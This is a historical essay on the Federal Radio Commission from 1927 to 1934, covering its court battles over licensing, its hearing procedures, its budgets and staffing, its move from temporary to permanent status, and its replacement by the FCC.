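By the summer of 1932 the Radio Division had 159 people in the field, while the commission's whole staff numbered 124. Most of the people who could check whether stations obeyed the commission's rules worked for the Commerce Department. Public Law 212 of 30 June 1932 provided for the division's transfer to the commission, and Hoover, now president, completed it by Executive Order 5892 on 20 July.

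Terrell moved to the commission with his inspectors and headed its new Division of Field Operations, which divided the continental United States into 20 districts and reassigned some of the staff among them. The commission also took over assigning call letters and keeping the records of licensed operators. It no longer had to send applications and licences through another department.

The commission's appropriation rose from $465,380 to $872,000 for the year to June 1933. The increase, about $407,000, is roughly what the field service cost. Total staff rose to 237, but only 117 of them were in the field, 42 fewer than a year earlier. That left 120 for everything else, slightly fewer than the commission had employed before it took on the extra paperwork.

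The field staff shrank by about a quarter, while frequency measurements fell by 23 per cent and ship inspections by 22 per cent. The remaining inspectors made about as many measurements per person as before. The transfer may not have caused the staff cuts, since the government was reducing staff and salaries during the Depression.

Inspections of broadcasting stations rose from 1,193 to 1,329, while inspections of other land stations fell by a third and those of amateur stations by 40 per cent. The commission seems to have used its new control over the inspectors to put more of their time into broadcasting. It could not have ordered this while they belonged to the Commerce Department, even with Terrell's cooperation, which it had praised warmly in 1929.

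The earlier arrangement had still served the commission well in its first years. In 1927 the commission could not have paid for 63 experienced inspectors, let alone trained them. The Commerce Department later more than doubled their number without drawing on the commission's budget. The commission got much less from its borrowed engineers, who were few and soon left.

The inspectors' evidence also became easier to use in court. In the year after the transfer, field staff investigated 92 unlicensed broadcasting stations. Some owners, particularly in Texas, claimed federal law did not apply to them because their signals stayed within the state. Inspectors collected evidence that the signals crossed state lines or interfered with out-of-state stations. Many owners shut down when they saw the evidence, and a commission lawyer helped federal prosecutors with the remaining cases.

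## The commission in court

Inspectors could show that a station had broken a rule, but only a court could settle whether the rule was lawful. When the commission began licensing stations in 1927, no judge had yet interpreted the Radio Act. For legal help, the commission had Sykes, who had been a judge, and one lawyer on loan from the Justice Department.

Louis Caldwell, who had appeared for the *Chicago Tribune* at the commission's first hearings, became its general counsel on 25 June 1928, but only for a limited period. Four men had held the post by June 1932. The legal division had three people in July 1928 and 16 a year later. The larger figure probably included clerks, because the Federal Radio Commission's sixth annual report lists only eight lawyers in June 1932: the general counsel, two assistants and five junior attorneys.

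Besides arguing appeals, these lawyers checked applications, looked into complaints and drafted rules. At every hearing, one of them advised on evidence and cross-examined witnesses, without taking any applicant's side. When a station appealed, the commission had 20 days to send the court all the papers and a written statement of its reasons. The commission saw itself as neutral and tried, without success, to have the court stop naming it as the opponent in each case.

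### The first challenges

Station owners filed three appeals in 1927, and two radio users each filed one in August 1928, but all five ended before the court ruled. The real tests came after General Order 32, which told 164 stations to justify themselves, and after the reallocation of November 1928. In its third annual report, the Federal Radio Commission counted 25 cases for the year, 20 of them in the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia.

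The argument that most threatened the commission was that a station's place on the air was property. If it was, closing a station might entitle its owner to compensation, which the commission had no money to pay. Two Chicago owners made this argument when they asked a federal court to stop the government from prosecuting them. They also argued that the "public interest" standard was too vague to be law. The court rejected both arguments and upheld the waiver in which applicants gave up claims based on past use. After the commission refused to renew the licence of another Chicago owner, the American Bond and Mortgage Company, the company announced that it would broadcast without one. The Attorney General got an injunction against the company.

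A small New Jersey station, WTRL, argued that a 100-watt station was too local to be interstate commerce, which the Constitution allows Congress to regulate. On 4 November 1929 the appeals court in Washington answered that WTRL's signals could cross state lines and interfere with stations elsewhere. The commission had tried to stop the appeal by pointing out that the licence would have lasted only three months and so would have expired long before the case was decided. The judges replied that, by this reasoning, hardly any owner could appeal.

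On the same day the court upheld the ban on portable stations. It also ruled that being run by a city gave WNYC, New York City's station, no special claim to full broadcasting time.

The commission lost one of the day's cases. The Richmond Development Corporation had asked for more time to finish a station in Roanoke, Virginia. The commissioners split two to two on whether to reconsider an earlier refusal, with no fifth vote to break the tie, so the refusal stood. The court ordered the extension because the company had worked diligently and the delays were not its fault.

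### WGY and the limits of the appeals court

The commission had already lost a more important case, over General Electric's station WGY in Schenectady. In the 1928 reallocation, it gave the night hours on WGY's channel to KGO in Oakland, California, which General Electric also owned. WGY could broadcast only until sunset in Oakland, which is about 8 p.m. New York time in November.

General Electric obtained a stay, an order that let WGY keep its old hours until the court decided. The State of New York joined the appeal. On 25 February 1929 the court ruled that cutting a station's hours counted as refusing its application, so the owner could appeal. It also found the cut unreasonable and not in the public interest.

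The commission had argued that judges could correct only arbitrary decisions. The court did not discuss this argument, but decided for itself what hours WGY should have. Section 16 of the Radio Act seemed to permit this, because it let the court "alter or revise" the commission's decisions.

Appeals were awkward for a national plan because the court heard one station's case at a time, while a change in that station's hours affected others on the channel and the balance between zones. In a later case involving three Chicago stations, the judges left the 1928 reallocation standing but changed the hours on one channel. They cut WLS from five-sevenths of the time to half and gave the difference to WENR. WLS asked the Supreme Court to review the order, was refused, and then sued in Chicago to overturn it.

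The commission also took the WGY ruling to the Supreme Court, which agreed in October 1929 to hear the case. At the argument in January the justices indicated that they had no jurisdiction, and they confirmed this in a written opinion on 19 May 1930. They reasoned that the Constitution lets the Supreme Court review only judicial decisions, and that the appeals court was acting as a higher licensing authority because Congress had allowed it to remake the commission's choices. According to the Federal Radio Commission (1930), the opinion made a change in the law immediately necessary. Until Congress acted, the appeals court had the final say on who could broadcast and when.

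Congress acted within six weeks, and President Hoover signed the amendment on 1 July 1930. The court could now review only questions of law. It had to accept the commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them, unless they were clearly arbitrary or capricious. If it found an error, it had to send the case back to the commission instead of writing a new decision. The Supreme Court could then review the court's rulings.

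The amendment also let more people appeal. Under the original section, only an applicant whom the commission had refused could appeal against a licensing decision. The owner of WTMJ in Milwaukee therefore could not appeal when the commission let a Maine station on the same frequency broadcast at higher power, which reduced the area WTMJ could serve. After July 1930, anyone harmed by another station's licence could go to court.

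### The channel shift that three owners stopped

By early 1930 improved transmitters were causing cross-talk, in which a powerful station can be heard on nearby channels. The commission's engineers spent several months comparing hundreds of ways to rearrange the clear-channel stations. On 7 April the commission adopted the best of them as General Order 87, to take effect at 3 a.m. on 30 April. Stations that objected could have a hearing on 17 June, seven weeks after they had moved.

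Three owners obtained restraining orders, and the whole shift stopped. The owners of WHAS in Louisville, WHAM in Rochester and KYW in Chicago were among those who went to court. The commission then amended its orders to offer hearings first, but the appeals court ruled that the original orders were void and that the amendments had not cured them. Under the amended orders, WHAM had to show why it should not move, and the judges said this was not the kind of hearing the Radio Act required. The commission later repealed the orders.

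The court ruled that the stations were entitled to notice and a hearing, on clearly defined issues, before they lost their frequencies. It did not say that the engineers were wrong. The commission had used much the same method for the reallocations of June 1927 and November 1928.

### Examiners and a code of procedure

Until 1930 the commissioners conducted hearings themselves, 240 of them in the year to June 1930, although Congress had allowed them from the beginning to use examiners, officials who preside at a hearing, take the evidence and recommend a decision. The commission said it had not felt justified in delegating hearings before it had an established procedure. It blamed the delay in writing one partly on its temporary status and partly on the lack of an agency to copy.

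On 25 June 1930 it adopted a code, General Order 93, and created posts for three examiners. Both the code and the examiners were at work from the start of September. When the commission doubted that it should grant an application, the case now went through these steps:

1. The commission notified the applicant and every station that the decision might harm.
2. The applicant had to say in advance what facts he would prove. If he did not reply, he lost without a hearing.
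3. An examiner heard the witnesses, while one of the commission's lawyers cross-examined for the public side.
4. The examiner sent the commission the transcript and his recommendation, with copies to the parties.
5. Any party could list errors in the report, page by page, and ask to argue before the commissioners.
6. The commissioners decided.

An applicant who lost had to wait a year before making essentially the same request again. The wait also mattered to existing stations, because a station owner with a good frequency might have to defend it in Washington against one applicant after another, at his own expense. The commission admitted that for a small operator the cost of attending every hearing was "virtually prohibitive". It tried to reduce the cost by hearing related applications together and taking more testimony outside Washington.

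The examiners began with more than 400 applications waiting. By June 1931 they had heard 343, of which only 57 still lacked a report. In February 1932 the commission tightened the rules again. It stopped accepting affidavits as evidence because nobody could cross-examine the person who had signed them. It could still grant a straightforward application without a hearing, but any station the grant would harm had 20 days to protest. A protest normally suspended the new licence until the commission held a hearing. Under this rule, the owner of WTMJ could have contested the Maine station's extra power before it did much harm.

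### Wins and losses

The annual reports describe the appeals court's final rulings on the commission's decisions as follows. An opinion that settled several appeals counts once, except in 1932, when the report gives only the number of cases.

| Year to 30 June | Upheld | Reversed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1929 | 0 | 1 (WGY) | None |
| 1930 | 4 | 1 (Roanoke) | 1 partly changed (the Chicago stations), 1 outside the court's jurisdiction |
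| 1931 | 6 | 3 | None |
| 1932 | 9 | 0 | None |

The figures for 1931 make the commission's record look slightly better than it was. Westinghouse, which owned KYW, and the *Milwaukee Journal*, which owned WTMJ, had each brought four appeals. If each appeal is counted separately, the commission lost eight that year, won six and had one dismissed. The table also leaves out the injunction that WHAM won, which the appeals court upheld that year.

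The 1931 cases are the best evidence of why the commission won or lost. It won all six in which it had held a hearing and then refused an application. The three it lost all arose from changes it had made without first hearing the stations affected. Besides the channel shift, it had put a condition in KYW's licence that would have ended the station's use of its frequency if an applicant from the second zone wanted it. It had also altered the power or frequency of other stations on WTMJ's channel. The commission made all of these decisions before the new code.

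One of the six wins concerned KFKB in Milford, Kansas, which John Brinkley, a doctor, had used to promote his medical practice. On his "medical question box" programme he prescribed for listeners he had never examined, and druggists who filled his prescriptions paid him part of the price. The commission refused to renew the licence. Brinkley's company called this censorship, but the court answered that the commission had not inspected any programme before broadcast and had only considered the station's past conduct, as it was entitled to do. Bellows had worried in 1927 that choosing among stations would amount to censorship. The ruling gave the commission considerable freedom to take programmes into account when choosing.

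In the Federal Radio Commission's account of these six cases, the court repeatedly applied a rule from its 1929 WTRL decision that it would accept the commission's findings after a hearing unless they were plainly against the evidence. This friendlier rule therefore predated the 1930 amendment, the code and the examiners. But it helped the commission only when there had been a hearing and the judges had a record to read. The code made such a record routine, which probably explains much of the improvement from 1931 to 1932.

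The number of lawyers is a weaker explanation for that improvement. The legal division grew fastest between July 1928 and July 1929, yet the commission still had decisions reversed in each of the next two fiscal years. In 1932, when it won every case, one of its three assistant general counsel posts was vacant. The lawyers mattered more indirectly, because somebody had to define the issues in the 1,035 applications set for hearing that year and prepare the commission's evidence. A commission with one borrowed lawyer could not have produced these records.

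In fiscal 1931 the court also dismissed five appeals because the appellants had not paid to print the record or had not filed a brief. A small station owner might have had a good case but been unable to afford the appeal, so the commission's success rate in court does not show how often it was right.

### Nelson Brothers and the power to close a good station

In January 1931 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a station owner had property rights in broadcasting. Lower courts had sent it questions from two of the Chicago suits, but it dismissed the questions as too broad to answer. The case that settled the matter began with an application from WJKS in Gary, Indiana.

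WJKS applied for 560 kilocycles, which two Chicago stations shared. The Nelson Brothers Bond and Mortgage Company owned one, WIBO, and the North Shore Church owned the other, WPCC. An examiner recommended refusing the application, but in 1931 the commissioners overruled him. They gave WJKS the frequency and ended the licences of both Chicago stations.

The commissioners found that WJKS was Gary's only station and served the immigrant communities of a large steel town. Chicago listeners could get programmes like those on WIBO and WPCC from other stations. The quotas strengthened the case for Gary, because Illinois was over its share and Indiana was under. Both states were in the fourth zone, so the move would not add to the zone's total. The quotas gave the commission a reason to close the Chicago stations without having to show that they were bad.

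The appeals court called the commission's decision arbitrary and capricious because the Chicago stations had been serving the public. The Supreme Court could now review that ruling, since the 1930 amendment had limited the appeals court to questions of law. On 8 May 1933 it reversed the appeals court and upheld the commission.

Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Congress could authorise the commission to close stations because there were too few frequencies for everyone. Owners had invested knowing that the government could regulate them, so they had no right to override this power. The "public interest" standard was specific enough when read with the purpose of the Act and the nature of radio. The commission could take a frequency from a state with more than its share even if the station using it gave good service. The Chicago owners had received notice and a hearing, so the procedure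 was fair.

The commissioners had needed this power in 1927, when they thought that 400 stations had to close. The Supreme Court confirmed it six years after the commission was created and about a year before it was abolished.

### Was the fear of injunctions justified?

Sykes had told Congress that refusing licences in 1927 would have tied up the band in injunctions. The court record partly supports him. WGY kept its evening hours under a stay until it won. In 1929 several companies that wanted short-wave frequencies asked for similar stays, which the commission said would have kept everyone off the channels until the appeals ended, and in 1930 three owners stopped a national plan.

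One dispute left the commission caught between two courts. The commission carried out stay orders from the appeals court in Washington. A Connecticut station then complained that this had in effect revoked its licence, and a federal judge in Connecticut issued a restraining order. The court dismissed the case the following year.

Other judges were harder to persuade. The Chicago court refused preliminary injunctions to both owners who claimed property rights. A Washington judge refused one to a press company because the company could use the ordinary appeal. WBBM in Chicago obtained a temporary restraining order against a station in Madison, Wisconsin, but after a hearing the court refused a preliminary injunction. Injunctions were most dangerous to the commission when it had changed a station's position without first hearing the owner. The courts usually supported the commission when it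 had held a hearing and closed the station, as with WTRL and KFKB.

The commissioners could not have known in 1927 that the law would turn out to be more favourable than they expected. Their fear was reasonable, because the most recent guidance, the Illinois ruling of 1926 for WGN, suggested that an early station could own its position.

The plan they chose was also open to legal challenge. In June 1927 they moved nearly every station before offering hearings, a sequence the appeals court later rejected. The old licences had ended under the new Act, so the commission might have had a better defence than it had in 1930. But it probably avoided a serious challenge mainly because it left every station on the air. An owner with a poor frequency could still ask for a better one, and had less reason to sue than an owner with none.

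## Yearly extensions, permanence and replacement by the FCC

While the commission was defending its licensing powers in court, Congress renewed them for a year in March 1928, for less than ten months in March 1929, and without a time limit in December 1929. In June 1934 Congress abolished the commission and gave its work to the FCC.

### The extensions of 1928 and 1929

The first extension came twelve days late. Under the Radio Act, most of the commission's powers passed to the Secretary of Commerce on 16 March 1928, a year after its first meeting, and Coolidge did not sign the extension until 28 March. The Secretary was formally the licensing authority in between. The new law covered the gap by changing one year after the first meeting to two years throughout the Radio Act.

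In the same law, *An Act Continuing for one year the powers and authority* (1928), Congress passed the Davis Amendment and shortened the commissioners' terms. All five terms ended on 23 February 1929, three weeks before the licensing powers did. Until January 1930 no broadcasting licence could last more than three months, although the Radio Act had allowed three years. Licences for other stations could last up to a year.

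The three-month limit on licences changed little at first, because the commission was already renewing them for only a month or two at a time. The limit applied to whoever held the licensing power, so it would also have bound the Secretary if the commission's powers had lapsed in 1929. Congress probably wanted to stop anyone from fixing the stations' positions for years while the Davis Amendment was still new.

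A House committee held hearings on the next extension from 8 January to 4 February 1929, and a Senate committee held its own from 4 to 8 February. Both were considering an extension to 16 March 1930, the date in the title of the Senate hearings, *Continuing Federal Radio Commission to Mar. 16, 1930* (1929). *Time* reported that the House passed its bill with a date in mid-March 1930. But the law of 4 March 1929 extended the commission's powers only to 31 December 1929, so the Senate, or negotiators from the two chambers, must have shortened the period after the House voted. The section on commissioners' salaries still ran to March 1930, apparently because nobody had changed it to match.

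The compilation *Radio Laws of the U S* (1931) reprints all three extension laws. Their main terms were:

| | 28 March 1928 | 4 March 1929 | 18 December 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing powers last until | 16 March 1929 | 31 December 1929 | Congress provides otherwise |
| Commissioners' terms end | 23 February 1929 | 23 February 1930 | No change |
| $10,000 salaries last until | 16 March 1929 | 16 March 1930 | Congress provides otherwise |
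| Three-month limit on broadcasting licences lasts until | 1 January 1930 | 1 January 1931 | No change |
| New senior posts | None | General counsel and up to three assistants | Chief engineer and up to two assistants |

The commissioners who were staying asked the House committee in 1929 to continue the commission because many of its problems remained unsolved. According to Radio Broadcast's *A Well-Balanced Federal Radio Commission* (1929), only Orestes Caldwell, who was leaving, spoke against regulation by commission. Broadcasters generally did not mind whether the commission or the Commerce Department regulated them.

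Witnesses also criticised individual decisions, especially the grant of 40 short-wave channels to the Universal Wireless Communication Company, which wanted to compete with the telegraph companies. Radio Broadcast thought, from the testimony, that the commission had little evidence that the company could use so many channels well. But the magazine also considered such questions "altogether too complex for brief annual consideration by Congress". The expiry date gave members of Congress a reason to examine a doubtful grant, but they had only a few weeks to understand it. The hearings also took up the commissioners' time while stations were contesting the reallocation of November 1928.

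### Permanence in December 1929

The Senate passed the third extension on 16 December 1929, and it became law two days later, thirteen days before the commission's powers would have lapsed. The commission would now keep them "until otherwise provided for by law". Congress could still take them away, as it can with any agency it has created, but the commission would no longer lose its main work if Congress did nothing.

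The Federal Radio Commission was a temporary body until 18 December 1929, according to its fourth annual report. Summaries of its history often date its permanence to 1930, perhaps because the commissioners' terms still ended on 23 February 1930. Hoover reappointed all five members, who finally received the long, staggered terms that Congress had planned in 1927, from two years for Robinson to six for General Charles Saltzman. The members elected Saltzman chairman on 28 February.

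The law of December 1929 also created the permanent post of chief engineer that the commission had requested a month earlier, at $10,000 a year. The general counsel had been entitled to the same salary since March, so the heads of the legal and engineering divisions could now both earn as much as a commissioner. A correspondent in Time's *Pay, Military and Civilian* contrasted the chief engineer's salary with the pay of the Army and Navy officers who had been doing the commission's engineering.

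### Hiring and planning with an expiry date

The commission said that its temporary status had restricted its hiring and planning. Louis Caldwell, its former general counsel, made a similar point about hiring lawyers and engineers, who might lose their posts if radio regulation went back to the Commerce Department.

The commission's temporary status seems to have had a limited effect on hiring. Between July 1928 and July 1929, when it was still temporary, its staff grew from 31 to 90, counting the commissioners. The section that recorded applications and issued licences grew from 3 people to 17. Clerks could presumably move to another government office if the commission closed. Temporary status mattered more for senior specialists, who had careers elsewhere to give up.

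Permanent status also affected how the commission organised its work. During 1930 it set up a division to index the files it had accumulated since 1927, and replaced methods it had used as a temporary body with ones meant to allow for growth. It reported that applications took much less time on average, even though it had received 8,543 in the year to June 1930, nearly a quarter more than the year before. Its rules were scattered among numbered general orders until November 1931, when it adopted a single code and sent every station a loose-leaf copy that could be updated.

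The commission may have delayed some decisions for the same reason. It had postponed its 1928 limit on chain programmes after listeners protested. It later extended the postponement to 31 December 1929, the day its licensing powers were due to end, and then cancelled the limit. The commission had little reason to fight the networks when it might soon lose its powers. But the listeners' protests would have been a good reason to hesitate even if its mandate had been permanent.

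The three-month licences caused the clearest problem. All broadcasting licences expired on the same day, so four times a year the staff had to examine renewal applications from more than 600 stations at once. The Federal Radio Commission called this "an enormous load" in its fifth annual report. Congress's three-month limit ended on 1 January 1931. In April the commission adopted six-month licences and divided the stations into six groups whose licences expired on different dates.

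The commission said it issued longer licences because broadcasting had become more stable, so it needed to move stations less often. This may be true, but the law did not allow longer licences before January. In the following year the commission received 2,519 broadcasting applications, 1,265 fewer than the year before. About 610 stations each applying twice a year instead of four times would mean about 1,220 fewer applications, so the longer licences account for almost all of the fall.

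Permanent status also made it easier to set deadlines that required expensive equipment. On 22 June 1931 the commission gave broadcasters a year to start keeping within 50 cycles of their assigned frequencies; the old limit was 500. It could have set a one-year deadline in 1929, but station owners might reasonably have waited to see whether the commission would last long enough to enforce it. Better transmitters also helped, and at an informal hearing in April 1931 the industry had unanimously agreed that much stricter frequency control was possible.

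### Who left, and where they went

Pickard resigned on 31 January 1929 to become vice-president of the Columbia network. Orestes Caldwell's resignation took effect on 23 February, when his term was ending anyway. The Senate confirmed Saltzman and William Starbuck on 2 May, according to the third annual report of the Federal Radio Commission. Both seats had stayed empty until then, Pickard's for thirteen weeks.

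The magazine Radio Broadcast had expected other successors. It praised the nominations of Arthur Batcheller, a government radio supervisor, and Cyril Jansky, who both knew the allocation problem well, but neither joined the commission. The magazine wrote that congressional interference and the commission's poor record made it hard to attract competent people who knew the situation, and expressed hope that Batcheller would overcome his "natural reluctance" to accept. The men who took the seats still had technical backgrounds. Saltzman had led the Army Signal Corps, and Starbuck was an engineer and patent lawyer.

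Pickard's move was awkward because he had helped write the reallocation that took effect less than three months before he left, and he joined a company whose stations depended on the commission's decisions. Short terms made such moves more likely, because a commissioner whose job might end in February had to look for another one, and the companies he regulated were among those most likely to want his knowledge. Bellows, who had come from the Minneapolis station WCCO, was managing it again by 1929. He also chaired the legislative committee of the National Association of Broadcasters, and at the House hearings he argued for gradual changes to the frequency plan.

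By early 1930 ten men had held the five seats, and of the original members only Sykes remained. Caldwell, the former general counsel, complained that Congress had twice cut the commissioners' terms to a year and that its committees had subjected them to "gruelling inquisitions" at the end of each term. He also counted three general counsels in eighteen months, including himself. The second, Bethuel Webster, resigned on 15 December 1929, three days before the commission became permanent. The third, Thad Brown, came from the same post at the Federal Power Commission.

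The commission's membership became stable before the commission itself was made permanent. The same five men served together from 2 May 1929 until 15 January 1932, when Robinson resigned a little over a month before his term was due to end and Brown took his seat. Saltzman left in July 1932, and James Hanley did not replace him until 1 April 1933, so the fourth zone went more than eight months without its own commissioner, about twice as long as the second zone had after Bullard's death in 1927.

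Sykes's term also ran out during that vacancy, on 23 February 1933, and he was not reappointed until 20 March. Hoover had lost the November election and Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March, so the delay probably had more to do with the change of president than with radio. The commission's permanent status did not ensure that a president or the Senate would fill a seat quickly.

The lawyers' jobs were still not permanent in June 1933. Almost all of the Federal Radio Commission's employees had civil service status by then, but its lawyers and its secretary did not, according to its seventh annual report. The commission had an acting general counsel at the time, and its third secretary since early 1930.

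### Money and staff from 1929

In 1928, the administration resisted the commission's requests for money more than Congress did. The Budget Bureau had allowed it about $152,400 for the year to June 1929, but Congress voted $301,467, almost twice as much (Radio Broadcast, 1928). The commission planned to spend the money on a chief attorney, two assistants, five radio experts and several examiners. It intended to ask for a million dollars and an office building the following year.

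It ended up with $355,183 for fiscal 1929 and then received less for fiscal 1930.

| Year to 30 June | Appropriation | Spent | Of which salaries | Staff at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | $355,183 | $275,345 | $203,553 | 90 |
| 1930 | $295,440 | About $292,000 | $255,674 | – |
| 1931 | $450,000 | $444,180 | $328,979 | 132 |
| 1932 | $465,380 | $454,198 | $359,061 | 124 |
| 1933 | $872,000 | $824,572 | $724,300 | 237 |
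| 1935 (FCC) | $1,146,885 | $1,139,117 | $893,571 | 442 |

In fiscal 1929 the commission left more than a fifth of its money unspent, probably because it hired new staff gradually during the year. In fiscal 1930, which began in July 1929, it paid all of them for the full year out of a smaller appropriation and had almost nothing left at the end. Louis Caldwell complained in March 1930 that the commission's recent funding had been "grossly inadequate", which fits its finances that year. The appropriation may have been cut partly because Congress, when planning the fiscal 1930 budget, had not yet decided whether the commission would keep its licensing powers beyond March 1929.

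The first full budget after the commission became permanent was 52 per cent larger, but some of the increase went on rent. In July 1930 the commission moved from the Interior Department's building, where it had been short of space, to the National Press Building. In fiscal 1931 it paid $44,012 in rent, about a tenth of its spending. In June 1932 it moved back into a government building to save the rent.

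The Federal Radio Commission's staff had fallen to 124 by then. The commission wrote in its sixth annual report that only "extreme efficiency" allowed fewer people to handle more work. It counted more than 40,000 matters needing a formal decision, up from about 30,000 the year before. The workload had grown, but by less than these totals suggest. Some 33,000 of the licences the commission granted in fiscal 1932 went to amateurs, and most of these needed far less work than a contested broadcasting case. Broadcasting and commercial applications had both fallen.

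The large rise in fiscal 1933 came mainly from the transfer of the Radio Division's inspectors.

### Wires and radio under several authorities

In fiscal 1930, companies opened a service that let anyone with a telephone in the United States or Europe talk to a passenger on the liner Leviathan at sea. The call went by wire to a radio station and then over the air. The Federal Radio Commission licensed the radio link, but the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 had put telephone companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which mainly regulated railways. The Postmaster General also had some duties related to wire communications.

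Even a company that sent telegrams only by radio had more than one regulator. The Federal Radio Commission licensed it, and in 1929 adopted a policy of licensing such services, as far as practicable, only to companies that agreed to serve the public as common carriers. But the commission could revoke a licence for unreasonable prices only after the Interstate Commerce Commission, or another federal body with the authority, had found the prices unreasonable.

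The division also made it hard to plan competition. RCA wanted a national radiotelegraph network to collect and deliver its overseas messages, partly because the telegraph companies, which had ties to the cable companies, did not welcome its business. The commission could help or hinder RCA and its rivals by assigning frequencies, but it had no authority over the wires they competed with and could not decide how to divide the country's message traffic between radio and wire.

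Congress was considering a single communications commission by early 1930. Louis Caldwell mentioned the pending bill in his article that March, less than three months after the radio commission had become permanent.

In 1933 Roosevelt asked Daniel Roper, his Secretary of Commerce, to appoint a committee from several departments to study communications. It recommended that "a single body" regulate the field, according to *Communications Act of 1934*, an account of the law's origins. The new agency would cover telephone, telegraph and broadcasting. Roosevelt sent Congress his message, *Federal Communications Commission*, on 26 February 1934. Senator Dill and Representative Sam Rayburn introduced bills the next day.

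Dill opened Senate hearings on 9 March. He said the bill was meant primarily to carry out the President's wish to combine existing regulatory powers (Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce, *Federal Communications Commission*, 1934). The trade newsletter Heinl Report (1934) had already reported that broadcasters would fight the bill. They failed to stop it, and the Communications Act became law on 19 June, less than four months after Roosevelt's message.

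### The FCC's first year

The new commission had seven members instead of five. They took office on 11 July 1934, with first terms of one to seven years so that one would expire each year. Sykes, who received the seven-year term, had outlasted every engineer and broadcaster appointed with him in 1927. Brown received the six-year term. Lafount and Hanley did not get seats.

Six days later the FCC set up separate divisions for broadcasting, telegraph and telephone, each made up of two commissioners and the chairman. This let the commissioners specialise by industry, whereas each radio commissioner had at first looked after a geographical zone.

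Much of the old commission survived. Congress abolished its members' offices but allowed the FCC to take over all the employees it needed, along with the commission's records and property. Congress also kept the core of the radio law, including licensing in the public interest. The commission's licence section stayed intact and took on applications for new telephone and telegraph lines. The FCC's first annual report (Federal Communications Commission, 1936) listed only six approvals of extra wire facilities, three for telephone companies and three for telegraph companies, while the same section issued thousands of radio licences.

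The quotas also survived, with an exception for small stations. The FCC authorised 31 of its 39 new stations that year under the exception and did not count them against any state's quota.

The FCC had a much easier start than its predecessor. It began with 233 employees and an appropriation of $1,146,885 for its first fiscal year, whereas the radio commission had only a few clerks in the spring of 1927. By June 1935 the FCC employed 442 people. Its Washington staff had grown from 121 to 329, and its field service had gained one person.

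### Why Congress replaced the commission

The radio commission had plenty of critics. Dill, who introduced the Senate bill in 1934, had attacked the commissioners as early as 1928. Interference persisted on the crowded channels, and the quotas caused complaints. The Senate was also worried about advertising. It passed a resolution that Dill and Senator James Couzens sponsored, directing the commission to investigate the commercial use of radio, and the commission reported in June 1932.

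Congress could have created a single regulator simply by giving the radio commission authority over wires and adding two seats. Instead it abolished the members' offices, which let Roosevelt choose all seven commissioners. Lafount's term would otherwise have lasted until February 1935 and Hanley's until February 1936. Roosevelt kept Brown, who had joined the commission under Hoover, but not Hanley, who had joined under Roosevelt himself, so his choices do not look like a simple purge of Hoover's appointees.

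The wish for a single regulator explains the timing and content of the change better. The proposal was before Congress early in 1930, when the radio commission had hardly begun to work as a permanent body. In 1932 Congress enlarged the commission by giving it the Commerce Department's inspectors, and in 1933 the Supreme Court confirmed its power to close stations. The Senate unanimously confirmed a new radio commissioner in the week of Roosevelt's message. Congress also took communications away from the Interstate Commerce Commission but left it in charge of railways.

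The new law would also have been a weak remedy for the radio commission's failures, because the FCC inherited its staff, its frequency plan and, for two more years, its regional quotas, and Congress still had not defined the public interest. In his January 1939 *Letter Recommending Reorganization of the Federal Communications Commission*, Roosevelt wrote that he was "thoroughly dissatisfied" with the FCC's legal framework and administrative machinery. He asked for new legislation with policies clear enough for the regulator to interpret without difficulty.

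## How far shortage of money, members and time explains the record

Shortage of money, members and time explains much of why the commission decided cases slowly and enforced its rules weakly in the early years, but much less of why some stations got the best channels. Large commercial stations did well in 1927, when the commission relied on the Commerce Department's money, and did even better after Congress gave the commission an appropriation, lawyers and a permanent mandate.

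| Period | Money | Members serving | Time left on licensing powers | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1927 | About $8,100 a month from the Commerce Department | Five, three of them confirmed | 9 months | First reallocation, which closed no stations |
| December 1927 to mid-March 1928 | The department's money, then $52,186 from Congress | Four, one of them confirmed | Under 4 months | Corrections to parts of the band |
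| November 1928 | $355,183 for the year | Five, all confirmed | 4 months | Second reallocation, with 40 clear channels |
| January to June 1930 | $295,440 for the year | Five | No end date | Written procedure, and a channel shift that owners stopped in court |
| July 1932 to March 1933 | $872,000 for the year | Four for most of the period | No end date | Transfer of the Commerce Department's inspectors |

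### What changed as the commission grew

Hearings are the easiest work to compare. The commissioners held 67 hearings in the ten months from late May 1927. After Congress raised the commission's appropriation by half, its new examiners heard 343 applications in the ten months from September 1930, about five times as many. But in July 1928, with a staff of about 30, the commissioners had dealt with about 110 stations in two weeks. So they could work quickly without much money when they were willing to put the burden of proof on station owners.

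These figures give a rough idea of what more money could have bought in 1927, when the commissioners thought 400 stations had to close. At the examiners' pace of about 34 hearings a month, 400 hearings would have taken nearly a year. In May 1927 the commission had less than ten months before it lost its licensing powers. Even with its 1931 staff, it would probably have run out of time to finish the hearings, and owners could then have appealed.

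Ordinary licensing also became faster, but money mattered less here. Applications and salary spending both rose by about a quarter in fiscal 1930, so the faster handling the commission reported probably came from better filing and methods. The longer licences of 1931 then reduced the number of applications.

The commission said that its temporary status had delayed the written procedure it adopted in June 1930. Rosen instead credits the lawsuits, and writes that before them the members heard applications informally and mostly kept no written record of their decisions. That overstates the informality of the 1927 hearings, which had a shorthand record, but the court defeats did give the commission a pressing reason to write rules. A larger budget cannot explain the procedure, because the commission adopted it at the end of a year in which its appropriation had fallen. The commission did need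 the next year's money to put the examiners to work.

Of all the commission's work, enforcement depended most directly on staff. But until 1932 the Commerce Department paid for the growth in inspectors and frequency measurements, so the commission's own appropriations are a poor guide to how well its rules were enforced.

### Money, members and time

In its first year the commission was short of money, confirmed members and time at once, so accounts of that year tend to treat the three shortages as one problem. Their effects are easier to tell apart in later periods.

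The best evidence that a shortage of money limited the commission's work comes from fiscal 1933, when the field staff shrank and its measurements and ship inspections fell almost in proportion. The simplest explanation is that a smaller staff could do less work. By then the commission was permanent and its rules on frequencies and procedure were settled, so temporary status and unsettled rules are unlikely causes. The move from the Commerce Department could have disrupted the inspectors' work, but they kept the same chief and the same kind of equipment.

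The effect of missing members is harder to detect. In the winter of 1927–28 the commission kept moving stations although the Senate had confirmed only one of its members. The long vacancy of 1932–33 is better evidence, because the commission then had money and a permanent mandate. During that vacancy it took over the inspectors and reorganised their districts. A missing vote could still decide a case, as when a two-to-two split left the refusal against the Roanoke company in place. The deaths of Bullard and Dillon deprived the commission of technical knowledge, which confirming the other members sooner would not have replaced.

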